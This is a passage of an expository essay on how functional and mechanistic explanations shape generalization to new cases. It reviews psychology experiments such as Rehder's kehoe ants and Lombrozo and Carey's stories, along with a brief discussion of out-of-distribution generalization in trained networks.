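# How functional and mechanistic explanations steer generalization to new cases

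## Explaining a property and extending it to new cases

Psychologists call it property generalization when someone who knows that one thing has a property judges whether another thing has it too. In *Explanation and inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) give the example of someone who learns that a mushroom species contains a fatal toxin and wants to know which other species contain one. A sensible approach is to ask why the known species is poisonous and then check whether the same reason applies to others. If the reason is that a particular metabolic process makes the toxin, the likely candidates are mushrooms that share the process. If the reason is that the toxin deters animals that eat fungi, the likely candidates are mushrooms that face similar predators. These two groups may or may not overlap.

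A mechanistic explanation accounts for something by its parts, processes or immediate causes. A functional explanation, also called teleological, accounts for it by its purpose, function or goal. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld explain several ordinary things both ways. A fawn has white spots because of its genes and prenatal conditions, and also to hide from predators on sun-flecked ground. A professor gives a pop quiz because she has noticed that her students come to class unprepared, and also to improve their grasp of the material.

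Joo, Yousif and Keil divide mechanistic explanations into two kinds. Roughly, constitutive explanations describe the parts at work inside a thing, and etiological explanations describe what brought it about. Lombrozo and Gwynne's materials do not separate the two kinds, so a gene, a dye and a special loom all count as mechanisms. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld treat functional explanations, which seem to explain a present thing by something that comes later, as shorthand for an ordinary causal story. Fawns have spots now because spots hid earlier fawns, which helped spots persist and spread. A useful effect without such a history is not a function in this sense. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that is not part of why people have noses.

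### Two reasons, both true

Both explanations of the fawn's spots are correct. Rival mechanistic explanations tend to exclude each other. For example, if one metabolic process makes a mushroom's toxin, another probably does not. But a metabolic process and a predator can both explain the toxin, since predators may be why the process has lasted. So two people can agree on every fact about a mushroom and still make different guesses about the next one, perhaps only because they put different explanations first.

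Lombrozo and Gwynne designed their experiments around this possibility. Every participant read both what causes a feature and what it is for. The explanation varied, with some participants giving their own and others receiving one from the experimenters. Any difference in their judgments about new cases therefore cannot come from one group having learned more about causes than another.

Lombrozo and Gwynne found that functional explanations reliably steered adults towards cases with the same function, but they found only weak signs that mechanistic explanations steered adults towards cases with the same mechanism. They had not expected this difference. *When and how children use explanations to guide generalizations* (Vasil, Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2022) found a clearer effect for mechanistic than for functional explanations in children aged four to seven.

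Adults also prefer to hear a thing's purpose before its workings. McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain*, asked 160 adults whether a teacher should first cover what a machine, body part or plant part is for or how it works. They chose what it is for well above chance. Another 320 adults each read one explanation and rated the order of its information from 1 to 100, and explanations that began with the purpose scored an estimated 18 points higher. People may prefer this order because the purpose of a thing usually concerns the whole, and in further studies participants wanted to hear about a whole before its parts. When they had to choose between the workings of a whole and the function of a part within a part, they preferred to hear the workings first.

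The order in which people prefer to hear explanations doesn't show how they will judge new cases. Someone who likes to hear what a lock is for before hearing how it works may still judge the next lock by its mechanism.

### The toxin in actual mushrooms

Lombrozo and Gwynne's mushroom is hypothetical, but amatoxins, the compounds in the death cap, cause most fatal poisonings by real mushrooms. They block RNA polymerase II, an enzyme that animal cells need to survive. According to *Genome of lethal Lepiota venenata*, the best-known amatoxin, α-amanitin, occurs in three genera (*Amanita*, *Galerina* and *Lepiota*) from distantly related families. Horizontal transfer, in which genes pass between organisms other than from parent to offspring, accounts for this distribution. In the preprint *The “dark magic mushroom” co-produces amatoxins and psilocybin*, Kunik, Christopher and colleagues (2026)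 review strong evidence that the toxin's genes spread between distant species this way. Someone who reasons from this process will look for the genes themselves, and will find them in families where kinship alone would not lead anyone to expect them.

The functional explanation is less certain. *How fungi defend themselves against microbial competitors and animal predators* (Künzler, 2018) treats α-amanitin as a defence. The fungus stores the toxin inside its cells, and animals take it in by eating them. In the death cap, the concentration is highest in the mushroom and lowest in the threads from which it grows. Kunik and colleagues regard defence against fungus-eaters as the leading hypothesis but consider the toxin's natural role unresolved.

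Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports only a loose inference, because many fungi fend off animals, and they use many different poisons. An ink cap mushroom makes proteins that are toxic to insects and nematodes. *Galerina indica*, the "dark magic mushroom" of the preprint's title, makes psilocybin as well as amatoxins, and defence is the leading hypothesis for psilocybin too. Shared predators therefore make it reasonable to expect some deterrent in a new mushroom, but give little reason to expect amatoxins in particular. How well a functional explanation guides generalization depends on how narrowly one describes the property.

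Generalizing from a shared process can also mislead, though only slightly in this case. Kunik and colleagues found an apparently working copy of the toxin gene in *Galerina indica*, with a core sequence identical to the one in species that make α-amanitin. Yet their chemical analysis detected no α-amanitin. The mushroom makes a closely related compound that lacks one hydroxyl group, presumably because a late step in the process has changed. This compound is probably weaker, though amatoxins of this sort are still toxic. Inferring from the gene that the mushroom makes α-amanitin would therefore be wrong about the exact compound but right that the mushroom is poisonous.

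### Cases that share one reason and not the other

Ordinary examples rarely reveal which reason a person is using, because causes and functions usually occur together. Vasil and colleagues begin with a fidget spinner, a toy with a ball bearing that lets it spin at the flick of a finger, which helps the user relieve nervous energy. Another fidget spinner has the same bearing and purpose, so a person who expects it to spin could be relying on either fact, or simply on its being a fidget spinner, which Vasil and colleagues count as a separate, categorical kind of explanation. To tell whether a person is relying on mechanism or function, an experimenter needs new items that differ from the original in a controlled way.

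A shared-mechanism case is a new item whose feature has the same cause as the known item's but serves a different function. For example, a skateboard wheel spins on a ball bearing, as the known item does, but it spins to carry a rider. A shared-function case is a new item whose feature serves the same function as the known item's but has a different cause. A coin that someone twirls on a desk during a long phone call spins to relieve nervous energy, as the known item does, but it has no bearing.

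The fidget spinner, the wheel and the coin all spin, so the question is whether they share some further detail. Suppose the fidget spinner turns almost silently. Someone who thinks of it as a thing with a good bearing has a reason to think the wheel is probably silent too. Someone who thinks of it as a thing for calming the nerves has some reason to think the same of the coin, since noise would defeat that purpose. The same person could expect both to be silent, so Lombrozo and Gwynne collected separate ratings for the two kinds of case.

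In all their questions, the new item already had the feature, and participants rated how likely it was to match the old item in some detail of that feature, such as the density of a pattern. Vasil and colleagues asked children a simpler question. Each child learned one thing that an object hidden in a box had in common with the original (its mechanism, function or name), then guessed whether the object had the feature at all. Part of the contrast between the adult and child results may therefore come from the difference in questions rather than in age.

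### Trained systems and unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning raises the same kind of problem. An AI system's training distribution is the range of inputs or situations on which its developers trained it, and an input or situation unlike those is out-of-distribution. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal definition, in which the joint probability distribution of inputs and correct outputs in training, P_train(X, Y), differs from the one in deployment, P_deploy(X, Y). They add that the label does not specify what has changed. For a system that learns by acting and collecting rewards, the change could be in the starting situation, what the system observes, how its surroundings respond to its actions, or the reward, and strong performance under one such change does not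 establish strong performance under another. Someone forecasting what a trained system will do out of distribution knows how it behaved in one set of cases and must judge whether it will behave the same way in others. This is property generalization with a behaviour as the property, and the forecaster can reason from what the system is for or from how it works internally.

A neural network's perfect performance in training doesn't determine how it will behave on new cases. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that has learned to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The trainers want the network to output x, but it may have learned to output x ⊕ y ("exclusive or"), which is 1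 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. The two rules give the same answer on every training photo because y is always 0. They give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow, so a network that learned x ⊕ y would call every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

Aaronson and colleagues say that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail like this. They object that the classic theorems about learning cannot explain why it doesn't, because those theorems assume that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the training data need not constrain behaviour in deployment. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the puzzle in 1946, when he invented the word "grue". In Aaronson and colleagues' version, it means green until a certain date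 and blue after that, so every emerald seen before that date supports "emeralds are grue" as much as "emeralds are green".

Aaronson and colleagues propose favouring rules that depend on few features. The rule x depends on one feature of the photo, and x ⊕ y depends on two. They prove that if the correct rule uses few features, then any rule that uses similarly few and fits enough training examples will, with high probability, also do well on a new distribution, provided that the old and new distributions match on the features that the correct rule uses and on those that the learned rule uses. The second part of this condition is harder for a forecaster to check, because knowing that the network is for telling cats from dogs shows that the animal matters, but not whether the network has also come to depend on the pixel.

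## How a known reason overrides overall resemblance

People who don't know why a thing has a property can still guess which other things share it by picking things that resemble it. In 1975 Lance Rips asked people to suppose that every member of one species on a small island had a new contagious disease, and to estimate what proportion of each other species would have it too. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of such research, reports two patterns in the answers. People extended the disease more readily between similar species, such as rabbits and dogs, than between less similar ones, such as rabbits and bears. They also made stronger inferences from a typical member of a group, such as a bluejay among birds, than from an atypical one, such as a goose.

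Later studies also found a diversity effect. People are more confident that all birds have a certain kind of bone when they learn that sparrows, hawks and chickens have it than when they learn that sparrows, robins and bluejays do. The similarity-coverage model, which Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990, explains all these effects by resemblance. On this model, a person judging whether all birds have the bone thinks of typical birds, finds the known case most like each one, and averages those similarities. The average is higher for sparrows, hawks and chickens because together they resemble more kinds of bird than three small songbirds do.

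Most of these experiments used blank properties, which are properties that participants know little or nothing about. Few people have any idea why a sparrow would have sesamoid bones, so they have little except resemblance to go on. The findings therefore don't show how people generalize when they know a reason for the property.

The model has trouble with familiar properties. Heit describes a study in which people judged how strongly one dog breed's ability to bite through barbed wire suggests that German shepherds can do so too. Dobermans resemble German shepherds far more than poodles do, yet people found the inference from poodles stronger, presumably because a German shepherd should be able to bite through anything a poodle can. Heit notes that resemblance might still explain this result. If people already assume that Rottweilers can bite through barbed wire, then poodles add a very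 different second case, and people usually find diverse evidence more convincing.

### Which resemblance counts

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and property effects in inductive reasoning*, found that how readily people generalize from one animal to another depends on the property, a pattern that no single measure of resemblance can explain. In two experiments, they told participants that one kind of animal has some property and asked how probable it was that another kind has it. Some properties were anatomical, such as a liver with two chambers that act as one, and others were behavioral, such as travelling in a zigzag path. Participants generalized the anatomical property more strongly than the behavioral one from bears to whales, which are both mammals, but generalized the behavioral property more strongly from tuna to whales, which both swim in the sea.

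A similar reversal appeared with hawks. People extended a two-chambered liver to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers, but they extended a preference for feeding at night more readily from tigers, which also hunt. If people relied on one fixed scale of resemblance, they would have favored the same animal for both properties.

In a third experiment, Heit and Rubinstein asked people to rate how similar pairs of animals were in anatomy or in behavior, then used the ratings to predict inferences from one animal to the other. Only anatomical similarity influenced inferences about anatomy, but both kinds of similarity influenced inferences about behavior, perhaps because an animal's body limits what it can do.

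Resemblance could still account for all this if people have several measures of similarity and choose one to suit the property, but something has to guide that choice. Heit suggests that people rely partly on explanatory reasoning about which features of an animal are likely to matter. Even young children seem to choose sensibly. In a study he reviews, four-year-olds learned facts about unfamiliar objects such as glass scissors. The children extended facts about use to metal scissors, but when they learned that the glass scissors would fracture in very cold water, they extended this to a glass bottle.

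### One explanation or two

Heit and Rubinstein varied the property and left participants to work out why it mattered. Steven Sloman's experiments rely more explicitly on explanations. His *When Explanations Compete* (2008), first published as a journal article in 1994, describes someone who learns that experienced electricians tend to earn in the top quarter of American incomes and wonders whether experienced car mechanics do too. A reasonable strategy is to ask why electricians earn so much and then decide whether the reason applies to mechanics.

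In two experiments, participants estimated how probable various statements were, both on their own and given a related fact. One statement was that many furniture movers have a hard time financing a house, and the related fact was that many secretaries do too. A moderate income explains both. Another statement was that many furniture movers have bad backs, and the related fact was that many secretaries do too. Here the explanations differ, since secretaries sit all day and furniture movers lift heavy things. Secretaries resemble furniture movers equally in both cases, so overall resemblance predicts about the same support for both statements.

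When a fact and a statement had the same explanation, learning the fact made people more willing to believe the statement. When the explanations differed, learning the fact made people less willing to believe the statement. A theory based on resemblance has trouble explaining this drop, because a weak resemblance should at worst leave belief in the statement unchanged.

Sloman attributes the drop to explanation discounting, a tendency to find other explanations less plausible when concentrating on one. Someone who has just explained secretaries' back problems by sitting may find it a little harder to think of lifting as a cause. This reasoning is doubtful because sitting can harm one person's back and lifting another's, so a reason that overrides resemblance can still mislead people.

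### The kehoe ants

Sloman relied on explanations that people already had or could easily think of. Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, invented both the explanations and the things they explained, which let him vary reasons and resemblance independently. In experiments published in 2006, he taught students about imaginary categories, including kehoe ants, a make of car and a kind of star. Each category had a few characteristic features, and in most of the experiments each feature appeared in 75% of the members. For example, 75% of kehoe ants had thick blood.

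Students then saw a member of the category with a new property. Some properties came with an explanation, such as an ant's immobility in cold weather, which was caused by its thick blood. Others, such as an exoskeleton coated with ionized calcium, had no explanation. Each student judged explained properties for one category and unexplained properties for another.

In the experiment that bears most directly on resemblance, 24 students rated how likely a second ant was to share the first ant's new property. Rehder varied how many features the two ants had in common and, separately, whether the second ant had the feature that caused the property. These ants illustrate the design:

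| | Iron-rich blood | Hyperactive immune system | Thick blood | Fast nest building | Matches with known ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ant, immobile in cold | yes | yes | yes | no | |
| Ant A | no | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| Ant B | no | no | yes | yes | 1 of 4 |
| Ant C | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 4 |
| Ant D | no | yes | no | yes | 1 of 4 |

When the property had no explanation, students relied on resemblance. They rated ants that matched on three features 34 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than ants that matched on one. When they had an explanation, the gap shrank to 6 points. They gave high ratings to ants like A and B, which have thick blood, and much lower ratings to ants like C and D, although C resembles the known ant as closely as A does. All but one of the students followed this pattern. The remaining 6-point gap was statistically reliable, so resemblance still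 had some effect.

Rehder found the same kind of shift in the effect of diversity among examples. Another 24 students saw two ants with the same new property and estimated what proportion of all kehoe ants had it. Without an explanation for the property, their estimates averaged 63.7 when the two ants differed in most features and 54.6 when the two were alike. With an explanation, their estimates were higher overall, averaging 75.0, and it made no difference whether the ants were alike.

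Typicality was harder to override. When 30 students made similar estimates from a single ant, typicality still affected their judgments of explained properties, though less than it affected their judgments of unexplained ones. This average combined two groups of 15. One group generalized explained properties more strongly and ignored how typical the ant was. The other relied on typicality throughout and generalized explained properties no more strongly than unexplained ones. Rehder concluded that people tend to use either the explanation or typicality, and seldom both. The groups are small and he identified them from the students' answers, but they suggest that people don't always use an explanation they have.

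### What makes a reason carry far

Explanations differ in how far they support a generalization, and Rehder proposed a simple rule for how far. Let P(C) be the proportion of a category that has the cause, and let m be the probability that the cause, when present, produces the new property N. Then

P(N) = m × P(C).

If 75% of kehoe ants have thick blood, and thick blood makes an ant immobile in the cold four times out of five, then 60% of kehoe ants should be immobile in the cold.

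Two preliminary experiments supported both halves of the rule. Students' average estimate for the new property was 89.9 when 90% of the category had the cause and 54.0 when 60% had it. When 75% had the cause, the average estimate was 86.0 if the cause always produced the property and 68.1 if it often but not always did. The estimate of 86.0 is higher than the rule allows, since a cause found in 75% of members can produce the property in at most 75% of them. Students may have allowed for other causes, which the rule leaves out, or they may have answered only roughly.

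The rule also helps explain why some causes seem better guides than others. For example, people would naturally expect a property due to an animal's DNA to generalize further than one due to its color. On this account, a deep cause supports a wide generalization because more members of the category have it. Another possible reason is that DNA is more central, in that many other features depend on it. Rehder tested the effect of centrality by telling students that one feature of the ants caused the other three. This made no difference to how far they generalized a property that the feature produced, as long as all four features were equally common. In a further experiment, every member of the category had one feature, which caused a second, which caused a third, which caused a fourth. Properties due to the first feature got an average rating of 91.5, and ratings fell for causes further along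 the chain. Students seem to have reasoned that each step sometimes fails, so fewer ants have each later feature.

### When resemblance still helps

Rehder's students could see whether each new ant had thick blood. Outside the laboratory, people often know the reason for a property but not whether that reason holds in the next case, and then resemblance is useful again. In *Combining causal and similarity-based reasoning*, Kemp, Shafto and colleagues (2006) give the example of a duck with a gene that causes it to produce an enzyme. Geese resemble ducks, so a goose is likely to carry the gene and therefore to produce the enzyme. Their Bayesian model, which uses both causal knowledge and resemblance, matched people's inferences about the properties of species well.

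Rehder's explanations were also on the screen at the moment of judgment, which probably made them hard to ignore. Knowledge that people already have can also have this effect. Heit describes research among the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who often did not prefer diverse evidence when judging how diseases spread among plants and animals. One of them, told that two similar kinds of tall palm could catch a disease, reasoned that it would easily reach the shorter palms below. American students mostly do prefer diverse evidence, but they sometimes reason similarly. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (Medin, Coley and colleagues, 2003), students were less convinced that all living things have an enzyme when told that sparrows and seeds share it than when told that sparrows and dogs do. Seeds differ from sparrows more than dogs do, but sparrows eat seeds and could have got the enzyme from them.

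In *Relations between premise similarity and inductive strength*, Heit and Feeney ran a new experiment on another apparent exception of this sort, which Medin and colleagues had predicted, and argued that similarity could account for it.

### Explaining and knowing more

These studies show that people use reasons when they generalize, but not that explaining a property has any effect beyond that of the facts in the explanation. As Lombrozo and Gwynne observe, Rehder's explanations came with extra causal information. The students who read that thick blood causes immobility learned a fact about ants, but no comparable fact about the calcium coating. Anyone who knew that fact would have reason to expect ants A and B to be immobile, whether or not they had asked why the first ant was.

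The earlier experiments have another form of the same problem. Heit and Rubinstein compared livers with zigzag swimming, and Sloman compared house loans with bad backs. People know different things about these properties, which alone could make their judgments differ. Lombrozo and Gwynne avoided this by giving every participant the same facts.

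## Why a purpose and a mechanism point to different new cases

Giving everyone the same facts makes sense only if people who know the same facts can still generalize differently. One reason to expect this is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can predict and explain the same object using different strategies, which he called stances. Someone who adopts the physical stance toward an alarm clock uses its electronic parts and the laws that govern them to work out what will happen when a button is pressed. Someone who adopts the design stance assumes that the object is a working alarm clock, and so expects that pressing the right buttons will make it ring some hours later.

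The design stance takes much less knowledge, because the prediction is the same whether the clock works electronically or by air pressure. But it assumes that the clock works as its makers intended, so it gives the wrong answer for a clock with a broken circuit. Lombrozo (2009), in *Explanation and categorization*, argues that the design stance is good enough for predicting what happens when someone presses a computer's power button, while the physical stance is better for predicting what happens when the computer runs in a magnetic field. She concludes that no stance is right for every question.

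The design stance also suggests that other alarm clocks will behave like this one, whatever is inside them, while the physical stance suggests that other devices with the same circuit will, even if they are not clocks.

The psychologist Frank Keil similarly argued that even young children have several "modes of construal", including a mechanical one and a functional one. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a mode as a kind of template that determines what type of relation a person looks for, and therefore which beliefs the person consults. For instance, explaining a fawn's spots by their function draws on beliefs about predators and forests, while explaining them by their mechanism draws on beliefs about genes.

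Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that an explanatory mode, a habit of explaining things by function or by mechanism, is a set of very general expectations that apply to mushrooms, computers and kangaroos alike. If so, a person who has just explained one thing by its function already expects that new things with the same function will probably be alike in other ways.

Psychologists disagree about how early people learn when a functional explanation is appropriate. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) reviews the dispute. Keil asked children to choose between two reasons why something is green, either that being green is better for it and helps there be more of it, or that tiny parts mix to give the color. Second graders preferred the first reason for plants and the second for emeralds. Deborah Kelemen objected that "better for" and "helps" sound right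 only for living things, so the wording may have guided the children. She asked whether a rock is pointy because small pieces of material collected on top of it or so that animals won't sit on it. Children chose the purpose even for rocks, whereas adults accepted purposes only for artifacts and parts of living things.

### When a useful effect is a purpose

In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a condition that could explain why adults are selective. On his account, an effect is a purpose that explains a feature exactly when the feature has that effect and is there because it has that effect. Seeing meets this condition for eyes, because eyes let people see, and people have eyes because eyes let their ancestors see.

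The nose holds up glasses but fails the second part, since people would have noses even if nobody had invented glasses. The bridge of a pair of glasses meets both parts. It rests on the nose, and glasses have a bridge because it does so. Someone who knows why glasses have a bridge can expect one on the next pair, even if that pair is made of a different material, but has no reason to expect people with poor eyesight to have noses better suited to glasses.

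Before Wright, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had pointed out that a person's goal can be shorthand for an earlier intention. Someone who crosses the road "to get to the other side" wanted to be there before setting out. Wright's condition covers this case and also processes that involve no intention, as long as a thing's effects help explain why it is there. He called such a history a consequence etiology. Examples include natural selection and an animal's habit of repeating whatever has brought it rewards. The behavior of an AI agent trained by reward may be another.

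Some philosophers deny that functions have anything to do with history. On Robert Cummins's account, the heart's function is to pump blood because that is what the heart contributes to the body now, however it came to be there. This fits the claim that hearts are for pumping blood, but makes it harder to say that hearts exist because they pump blood. It also gives less guidance about new cases, because knowing what a part contributes to one body isn't enough to predict where else such a part will be found, unless something makes useful parts more common.

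Lombrozo and Carey tested whether people's judgments follow Wright's condition. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories and asked which of several answers to a why-question were true and addressed the question. In one story, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and the best caves are large enough to echo. The story had three versions:

- Sally enlarges all the caves so that they will echo more loudly.
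- Sally doesn't know that visitors like the echoes, but she notices that they prefer the larger caves, so she enlarges them all.
- Sally enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer, and the visitors love the result.

The functional answer to why her caves are large was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Larger caves do produce audible echoes in all three versions, but this helps to explain why the caves are large only in the first two. Across all the stories, students accepted the functional answer 86% of the time when someone intended the effect, 50% of the time when the effect mattered without anyone intending it, and 17% of the time when the change was an accident. These rates did not differ reliably between stories about caves, artifacts and animal parts. So a useful effect was not enough for most students to accept the functional answer, which fits the example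 of the nose.

The 50% is harder to explain, because Wright's condition holds in those stories too. Lombrozo and Carey first checked whether students had missed the role of the effect. In a second experiment, students agreed 81% of the time that the person in the story probably wouldn't have made the change without the effect, but accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. So most students understood the effect's role, and some who understood it still rejected the explanation.

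Another possibility was that some people think a purpose requires an intention. If so, students should accept a functional explanation more often when someone intended the function. But when students read about lemurs whose large eyes help them catch insects, 94% accepted the functional explanation if natural selection had produced the eyes, and 78% accepted it if scientists had bred the lemurs for them. This difference was in the opposite direction and was not statistically reliable.

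Students were more likely to accept a functional explanation when the story fitted a pattern. In the fourth experiment, they read about Fred, who engineers weed-eating gophers and copies whichever features sell best without knowing why customers like them. The functional explanation was accepted by 58% of students who read one such story and 81% of those who first read two similar stories about Fred. Repeating the accident stories had no such effect, which suggests that the rise did not come just from reading about useful features several times.

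### Information for the next case

Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people accept a functional explanation when the function helped bring the feature about and did so in a way that fits a predictable pattern. To account for both requirements, they proposed a hypothesis called Explanation for Export, which holds that people explain things to get information that will help them predict and change other cases.

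When an unattended campfire starts a forest fire, oxygen is also necessary, but people explain the fire by the campfire. Oxygen is present almost everywhere, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict where the next fire will start. Campfires are present only in some places, so a ranger who knows about them can predict some fires and prevent others.

Similarly, if Sally enlarged her caves for the echoes, the echoes give some reason to expect large caves in other parks, since other owners will also want to please their visitors. If she didn't know about the echoes, they are a reason to expect large caves only where visitors are choosy and owners copy popular features without understanding them. Few people would assume this about the next park they visit, but reading about Fred several times gives them a reason to assume it about Fred.

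The hypothesis came after the results, and the first four experiments measured whether people accept an explanation, not what they infer from it. The fifth came closer to measuring inference, because students judged a functional explanation in one story and then rated how plausible it was that something similar would happen to the same person. Those who had accepted the explanation gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7, and those who had rejected it gave 5.5. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and judging the plausibility of a second event is not quite property generalization. Still, the result is what we would expect if people who accept an explanation also expect its pattern to recur.

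According to Explanation for Export, either a functional or a mechanistic explanation should help with new cases if its pattern recurs there, but the two patterns hold different things constant.

### Romeo and the iron filings

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo's attraction to Juliet with that of iron filings to a magnet. If nothing is in the way, Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings move towards the magnet. If an obstacle is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, while Romeo climbs the wall or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents. With Romeo, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

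Romeo shows equifinality, which means reaching the same end by different means when circumstances change. Someone who knows what Romeo wants can predict where he will finish, but not whether he will climb the wall or dig under it. Someone who knows how magnets act on iron can predict how the filings will move in a new arrangement, but can't count on their reaching any particular place. In new cases, a purpose is therefore a good guide to results but a poor one to methods, and the reverse is true of a mechanism.

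Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote the Romeo passage to illustrate a broader claim, that functional explanations are to some extent independent of mechanism. An alarm clock's function, for example, stays the same whatever parts carry it out. But unlike Romeo, a single clock doesn't change its means to suit the circumstances. It stays silent when its battery dies, just as a fawn keeps its spots when it moves to bare ground. Different clocks and different animals reach the same end by different means because designers keep making clocks that wake people and selection keeps favoring animals that avoid predators. A clock's function can therefore be a good reason to expect that another clock will ring in the morning, but not that this one will ring after falling into the bath.

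Even infants seem to distinguish an agent's goal from the means to it. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe studies in which Amanda Woodward and colleagues showed infants someone reaching for an object. Infants who took the reach as directed at a goal expected the person to pursue the same goal next time, even if that meant reaching in another direction. György Gergely and colleagues found that 12-month-olds expect an agent to take the most efficient route to its goal.

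Adults who know a function also pay less attention to mechanism. In an experiment Lombrozo published in 2010, participants read about a shrimp that eats three foods. The first can make the shrimp reflect ultraviolet light, the second would block this effect, and the third stops the second from blocking it. The first food therefore produces the effect directly, while the third only removes an obstacle. Half of the participants also learned that reflecting ultraviolet light helps the shrimp regulate its temperature, and that shrimp evolved to eat the first and third foods for this reason. These participants were more willing to call the third food a cause, and their ratings of the two foods were closer together.

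This indifference to mechanism can leave gaps in people's understanding that they don't notice. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of devices such as flush toilets and helicopters, perhaps because they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Adam Alter and colleagues found that people overestimated their understanding even more when they were thinking abstractly, which goes with attention to functions. They could be confident that an unfamiliar toilet will flush without knowing whether a worn valve would stop it.

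### One kind of understanding or two

If the two kinds of explanation hold different things constant, they might give people different kinds of understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish a weak version of this idea from a strong one. The weak differentiation thesis is that mechanistic and functional understanding are about importantly different things. The strong thesis adds that they involve different relations between the mind and the world. Both rest on the assumption that understanding something consists at least partly in mentally representing what depends on what.

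Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident of the weak thesis, that mechanistic and functional understanding represent different dependence relations and that each is more useful for some predictions than for others. They suggest that the two kinds of understanding may also feel different, since functional explanations perhaps satisfy people more readily, but admit that this goes beyond the data.

None of this establishes the strong thesis that knowledge of mechanisms and knowledge of functions are different kinds of knowledge. People know about mechanisms and functions in much the same way, even though these are different things to know about. Knowledge of statistics supports different inferences from knowledge of geometry, but few would call them different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that one is in danger also feels different from knowing that one is safe, and that doesn't make them different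 kinds either.

People could concentrate on any of countless dependence relations in the world. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that purposes and mechanisms keep turning up in philosophy and psychology because they pick out relations that tend to stay the same when background conditions change. This makes them useful for predicting events and intervening in them. The argument depends on what the world is like as well as on how people think, so it also implies that a purpose or a mechanism will be a poor guide wherever the relation is unstable.

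They offer two more tentative arguments for the strong thesis. The first is that someone who knows an alarm clock is for waking its owner can judge how well it does this, but a causal process alone provides no standard for judging it. A standard also needs a point of view, since camouflage that is good for the fawn is bad for the mountain lion. On this argument, mechanistic understanding resembles a belief, which is supposed to match the world, while functional understanding also resembles a desire, because it includes an idea of how the world would be better from somebody's perspective.

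The second argument is that people can accept a functional explanation while knowing little about causes. Someone can be satisfied that a clock beeps to wake its owner without knowing whether its parts are electronic or pneumatic, as long as some suitable process could have produced the beep. A person giving a mechanistic explanation can also be vague, saying only that the clock's electronics make it beep, but they are still making a claim about which process actually produced the beep.

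The second argument seems more relevant to generalization, because it implies that a person can fully accept a functional explanation without having any belief about mechanism to extend to new cases. But we don't need the strong thesis to explain why people generalize differently. Even if there is only one kind of understanding, directed sometimes at purposes and sometimes at mechanisms, we could still expect people to choose different new cases.

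### An illustration in numbers

The following model and its numbers are invented to illustrate the expected difference. Suppose a fawn's spots fade before winter, and someone wonders whether the spots of two other young animals do too. In the shared-function case, the spots hide the animal on sun-flecked ground, as the fawn's do, but different genes produce them. In the shared-mechanism case, the same genes produce the spots, but the spots help mothers recognize their young.

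Let w be the person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that function rather than mechanism fixes whether spots fade. If the new animal shares the relation that matters, the chance that its spots fade is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3, since spots might fade for other reasons. The two probabilities are then

shared-function case: 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

shared-mechanism case: 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.6w

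Two people who know all the same facts about the fawn can now disagree about both animals:

| Credence that function matters (w) | Shared-function case | Shared-mechanism case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

In this model, privileging one explanation means raising or lowering w. The right value of w also depends on the property being generalized. If the question were which pigment colors the spots, most people would probably lower w, for the same reason they would think about a computer's parts rather than its purpose to predict how a magnetic field would affect it.

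Because the two probabilities always add up to 1.2, one can rise only if the other falls. If people differ mainly in w, those who give high ratings to shared-function cases should therefore give low ratings to shared-mechanism cases. Lombrozo and Gwynne's measured correlations show no such trade-off.

Some people may still be weighing one reason against the other. People may also differ in how readily they generalize. Suppose a bold person uses 0.95 and 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 0.3, a cautious person uses 0.7 and 0.1, and both set w at 0.5. The bold person gives each animal a probability of 0.725, and the cautious person gives each 0.4. Such differences push the two ratings up or down together, which could hide a trade-off that comes from w.

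The model could also be wrong to treat function and mechanism as alternatives. Someone may think that spots fade partly because of the genes and partly because hiding matters less in winter, and so may expect both animals to resemble the fawn. An explanation could then raise one rating without lowering the other. An experimenter can test this by giving people one explanation or the other and comparing their ratings. If explanations work only by changing w, a functional explanation should lower the shared-mechanism rating by as much as it raises the shared-function rating. For example, moving w from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the shared-function rating by 0.30 and lowers the shared-mechanism rating by 0.30.

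## The experiments that set shared function against shared mechanism

Lombrozo and Gwynne's two experiments used the same eight invented items, four organisms and four artifacts. Each item had a feature with a stated cause and a stated function:

| Item | Feature | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narp, a plant | speckled pattern | the XP2 gene | attracts butterflies, which help with pollination |
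| Slive, a mammal | furry tail | exposure to UV light | keeps the tail warm |
| Brollig, a reptile | stripes | minerals in its diet | help it hide from predators |
| Flivvet, a bird | blue eyes | the P7 pigment | absorb sunlight to make vitamins |
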